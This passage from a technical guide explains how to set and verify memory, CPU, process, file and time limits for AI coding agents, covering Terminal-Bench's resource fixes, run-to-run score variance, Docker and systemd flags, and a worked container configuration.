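Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since corrected their limits twice. Version 2.1, released in May, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of those tasks had too little CPU, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently, and in some cases that was the benchmark's own reference solution.

For version 4.0, released in August, Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected the tasks to need, then chose a lower setting that didn't affect the final scores, according to their announcement. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark,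 compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains the change in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). He says agents had been failing some tasks because their budgets were too small, not because they couldn't do the work, and that reviewers saw this only when they looked at agents' behaviour across all the tasks. A reviewer often can't tell from a single failed attempt whether the task is hard or the container is too small.

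Most scores in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* are higher than those for version 3.0. Opus 5 rose from 42.7% to 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.6% to 37.3%. We can't attribute the whole increase to the new limits, because the maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired about twenty. They haven't published a comparison in which only the resources changed.

Terminal-Bench now treats any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires rerunning all earlier attempts. Correcting the tests that grade the work only requires regrading the old attempts.

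### How much scores vary without any change

Scores also vary when nothing in the set-up changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two harnesses and two settings for output randomness on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't help. A model should then always choose the most likely next token, but small rounding differences can still change which token that is. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

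This variation is as large as the effect of memory limits, but more runs average it out. They don't average out a limit that is too tight, because it affects every run. An operator who wants to measure what a limit does therefore needs enough runs at each setting. A standard formula gives a rough number:

```
runs per setting = 2 × (2.8 × spread / difference)²
```

The spread is the standard deviation between runs, and the factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues measured spreads of around 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 89 tasks of the same kind, the spread would be about 3.6 points (1.5 × √(500/89)), because it grows as the number of tasks shrinks.

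| Difference to detect | Runs of 500 tasks at each setting | Runs of 89 tasks at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1 | 6 |
| 2 points | 9 | About 50 |

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the SWE-bench result. With 227 problems and ten runs per setting, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 1 point, so a gap of 1.54 points or more would appear by chance about one time in eight. The steady rise at each step makes chance a less likely explanation, and a stronger model may vary less than the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Still, the result is much less certain than the 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench, for which Anthropic gives a p-value below 0.01.

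### Flags and defaults

Most operators set limits through container software or systemd rather than by writing to the kernel files directly. `systemd-run` starts a single command in its own cgroup. Its `-p` option applies a setting from the last column, as in `-p MemoryMax=4G`.

| What the kernel limits | Docker | Podman | `systemd-run` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | `--memory` | `--memory` | `MemoryMax` |
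| `memory.high` | No option | `--cgroup-conf=memory.high=...` | `MemoryHigh` |
| `memory.swap.max` | `--memory-swap` | `--memory-swap` | `MemorySwapMax` |
| `cpu.weight` | `--cpu-shares` | `--cpu-shares` | `CPUWeight` |
| `cpu.max` | `--cpus` | `--cpus` | `CPUQuota` |
| `cpuset.cpus` | `--cpuset-cpus` | `--cpuset-cpus` | `AllowedCPUs` |
| `pids.max` | `--pids-limit` | `--pids-limit` | `TasksMax` |
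| `io.max`, for writing | `--device-write-bps` | `--device-write-bps` | `IOWriteBandwidthMax` |
| Ulimits | `--ulimit` | `--ulimit` | `LimitNOFILE` and others |
| Disk space | `--storage-opt size=...` | `--storage-opt size=...` | No option |
| Elapsed time | No option | `--timeout` | `RuntimeMaxSec` |

Nearly all of these limits are off by default. Docker's *Resource constraints* states that a container can use as much memory and CPU time as the host's kernel allows. Podman doesn't limit memory or CPU time either, but it sets a process limit of 2,048. That limit is too high to protect a small machine from a fork bomb without other safeguards.

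Podman and Docker give a container only 64 MB in `/dev/shm` by default, a limit that is easy to overlook. Browser tests often need more and may crash even when the container has gigabytes of memory free. The option `--shm-size` raises the limit.

Docker's `--memory-swap` option sets the total of memory and swap, so a container with `--memory=4g --memory-swap=6g` gets 2 GB of swap. To turn swap off, the operator has to set both options to the same value. If the operator sets `--memory-swap=0` instead, Docker ignores it and allows the default amount of swap. Running `free` inside the container doesn't reveal the mistake, because it reports the host's swap.

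Docker and systemd also use different units for CPU limits, so two cores are `--cpus=2` in Docker and `CPUQuota=200%` in systemd. A systemd lesson, *Control CPU, memory, and tasks*, uses `CPUQuota=50%`, which means half of one core, not half of the machine. It also sets `MemoryHigh` to 400 MB and `MemoryMax` to 512 MB so that a service slows down before the kernel kills it. These memory settings suit a monitored web service better than an agent's test run, which could stall between the two limits.

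### The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex

Many developers run agents on their own computers without a container. Claude Code and Codex each have a local sandbox that restricts a command's network access and the files it can change. On Linux, the sandboxes use tools such as bubblewrap, which gives a command a private view of the file system, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. Neither tool can cap a command's memory, CPU time or number of processes.

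A command in one of these sandboxes therefore normally runs under the same limits as the user's terminal, which on most desktops means no memory limit. Claude Code's optional memory cgroup for shell commands is the exception.

On Linux, a user can put the whole agent under a limit by starting it like this:

```
systemd-run --user --scope \
  -p MemoryMax=4G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=256 claude
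```

The limits cover the harness and everything it starts. The same command works with `codex` in place of `claude`. Adding `-p CPUQuota=400%` caps CPU time at four cores, though older systemd releases may not let an ordinary user set it. Ulimits such as `LimitNOFILE` don't work with `--scope`, so the user has to set them in the shell beforehand.

To see which limits apply, the user can ask the agent to run `cat /proc/self/cgroup` and then read `memory.max` in that group and the groups above it.

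### Virtual machines with fixed memory

A virtual machine with 4 GiB of memory has its own kernel, which detects 4 GiB at startup, so `free` shows the right total and programs that size themselves by the machine's memory choose sensible values. The same programs may size themselves for 64 GiB in a container with a 4 GiB limit on a 64 GiB host.

When the virtual machine runs out of memory, its kernel treats the shortage as machine-wide and can kill any process inside, including the harness or a system service, but nothing in other sandboxes. The harness can detect these kills from the `oom_kill` line in `/proc/vmstat`. An operator who wants to protect the harness still needs a cgroup inside the virtual machine that limits the memory of the agent's commands, for example to 3.5 GiB.

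Sharing memory between agents is harder with virtual machines than with containers. The host allocates memory to a virtual machine only when the machine first uses it, but normally doesn't get it back when a program inside exits. After a burst like the one in the pydicom task, the host could reuse a container's memory within seconds, while a virtual machine would keep about 4 GB from the first large test run until it shut down. A virtual machine's page cache also ties up host memory, because the kernel inside fills free memory with file contents.

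With fixed memory, the operator has to reserve nearly as much as the amount at which a process is killed, as in Anthropic's strict setting. Giving an agent three times as much headroom takes three times as much of the host's RAM. Some virtual machines have a balloon driver, which returns unused memory to the host. This reduces the amount of host RAM each agent takes, but the driver may be too slow for a burst that lasts a second or two.

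If the operator over-commits memory anyway and the host runs out, the host's kernel is likely to kill the largest virtual machine and everything inside it, because each virtual machine runs as one very large process on the host.

On a Mac, Docker runs all its containers in one Linux virtual machine. The memory assigned to that machine limits the containers' combined memory use, even if no container has its own limit.

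### A configuration for one coding agent

Suppose an operator wants to run a coding agent whose harness uses 185 MB of memory. The project's tests peak at 2 GB with four workers, about 500 MB each, and take two and a half minutes on an idle machine. The host has 16 cores, 64 GiB of RAM and Docker. The harness runs in the same container as the agent's commands.

The memory limit starts from what the agent is known to need:

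| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Harness | 185 MB |
| Tests at their peak | 2,000 MB |
| Memory left over from repeated test runs | 500 MB |
| Temporary files in memory, kernel data and cached program code | 500 MB |
| Total | 3,185 MB |

The third row is the largest build-up that Zheng and colleagues measured, and the fourth is a guess. A limit of 4 GiB (4,295 MB) leaves another 1.1 GB for an approach that needs more memory than the tests do, such as installing a large package. This limit is nearly twice the expected peak of 2,185 MB. Anthropic applied its multiple of three to the benchmark's recommendations, not to measured peaks, so there is no strong reason to copy it here.

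The operator can budget 2.5 GiB per agent, a little more than the expected peak. If the operator leaves 4 GiB for the host, 24 agents fit, compared with 15 if each is budgeted the full 4 GiB. Docker doesn't reserve this memory, so the operator has to enforce the 24-agent limit.

This command starts the container:

```
docker run -d --name agent --init --user 1000:1000 \
  --memory=4g --memory-swap=4g \
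  --cpus=4 -e PYTEST_XDIST_AUTO_NUM_WORKERS=4 \
  --pids-limit=256 \
  --ulimit nofile=1024:4096 \
  --ulimit fsize=2147483648 \
  --ulimit core=0 \
  --storage-opt size=20G \
  --log-opt max-size=10m \
  agent-image
```

The harness then starts each command like this:

```
choom -n 500 -- timeout -k 10 1200 bash -c "pytest -n auto"
```

The reasons for the other numbers are as follows:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
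|---|---|---|
| Swap | None | A command that needs too much memory fails quickly and doesn't thrash the host's disk |
| CPU | 4 cores | Each of the four test workers can use a full core |
| Test workers | 4 | Without this setting, pytest could start 16 workers, which would need 8 GB |
| Processes and threads | 256 | About three times what the tests need, and low enough to stop a typical fork bomb |
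| Open files | 1,024 per process | Enough for most programs, and the agent can raise it to 4,096 for a test that needs more |
| Size of one file | 2 GiB | A runaway log can fill only a tenth of the disk |
| Core dumps | None | They can fill the disk and may contain passwords |
| Disk | 20 GiB | Room for packages and builds, while 24 agents can use at most 480 GiB |
| Time per command | 20 minutes | The tests could take 15 minutes on a busy host |

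The process limit depends on the memory limit. The tests need about 80 processes and threads if a numerical library starts 16 threads in each worker. A fork bomb whose copies use 15 MB each would need 3,840 MB to reach the process limit of 256. Adding the harness brings the total to 4,025 MB, just under the memory limit, so the kernel would block new copies before it had to kill processes to free memory. If the tests are also running, memory will run out first.

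The timeout allows for the worst case of CPU contention, when all 24 agents run tests at once. Each agent then gets two thirds of a core instead of four cores, and its tests take six times as long. This should be rare, because 24 agents would need only about three of the 16 cores at the average CPU use that Zheng and colleagues measured with Haiku.

If the container runs out of memory, the `choom` setting normally makes the kernel kill one of the command's processes rather than the harness. `timeout` sends SIGTERM after 20 minutes and SIGKILL ten seconds later. A harness with access to `cgroup.kill` can stop any programs that `timeout` misses.

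If a host doesn't meet the disk option's requirements, for example because it keeps Docker's data on ext4, the operator can use a fixed-size virtual disk instead. The 20 GiB limit covers the project folder only if the folder is inside the container.

### Checking that the limits hold

A typing error or an unsupported option can leave a limit switched off without any warning, so it is worth testing each one before the agent starts. The operator can open a temporary container by running the same `docker run` command with `-it --rm` in place of `-d --name agent`, and `bash` at the end. These commands only read the settings:

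```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup
cat memory.max         # 4294967296
cat memory.swap.max    # 0
cat cpu.max            # 400000 100000
cat pids.max           # 256
ulimit -Sn             # 1024
ulimit -f              # 2097152, in units of 1 KiB
df -h /                # a total size of 20G
```

The next commands try to exceed the limits by only a small amount, so they do no damage if a limit is missing, provided the host has eight idle cores, 5 GiB of free memory and 21 GiB of free disk space.

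| Limit | Command | Result if the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and swap | `python3 -c "b'x' * (5 * 1024**3)"` | "Killed", and exit code 137 |
| CPU | `for i in $(seq 8); do timeout 5 yes >/dev/null & done; wait` | `usage_usec` in `cpu.stat` rises by about 20 million, not 40 million |
| Processes | `for i in $(seq 300); do sleep 5 & done; wait` | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Open files | `python3 -c "f = [open('/dev/null') for i in range(2000)]"` | "Too many open files" |
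| File size | `truncate -s 3G /tmp/big` | "File size limit exceeded" |
| Disk | `for i in $(seq 21); do fallocate -l 1G /tmp/f$i; done` | "No space left on device" or "Disk quota exceeded" |

The process test starts 300 sleeping programs, which exit on their own after five seconds. This is much safer than a real fork bomb, which could take down the host if the limit didn't work. The file-size test takes up no disk space even if it succeeds, because `truncate` only sets the file's length. The files from the disk test disappear with the temporary container.

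The harness applies the timeout and the `choom` setting, so the operator has to test them through the agent. When the agent runs `cat /proc/self/oom_score_adj`, the command should print 500, and `sleep 1300` should time out after 20 minutes.

Once the agent is working, its success rate is a poor guide to whether the limits are too tight. By the earlier calculation, the spread between runs of 50 tasks would be nearly 5 percentage points, enough to hide most effects of a limit. The kernel's counters are more sensitive. If `oom_kill` in `memory.events` or `max` in `pids.events` rises during ordinary work, the operator can double the corresponding limit, rerun those tasks and check whether the commands that failed now finish.
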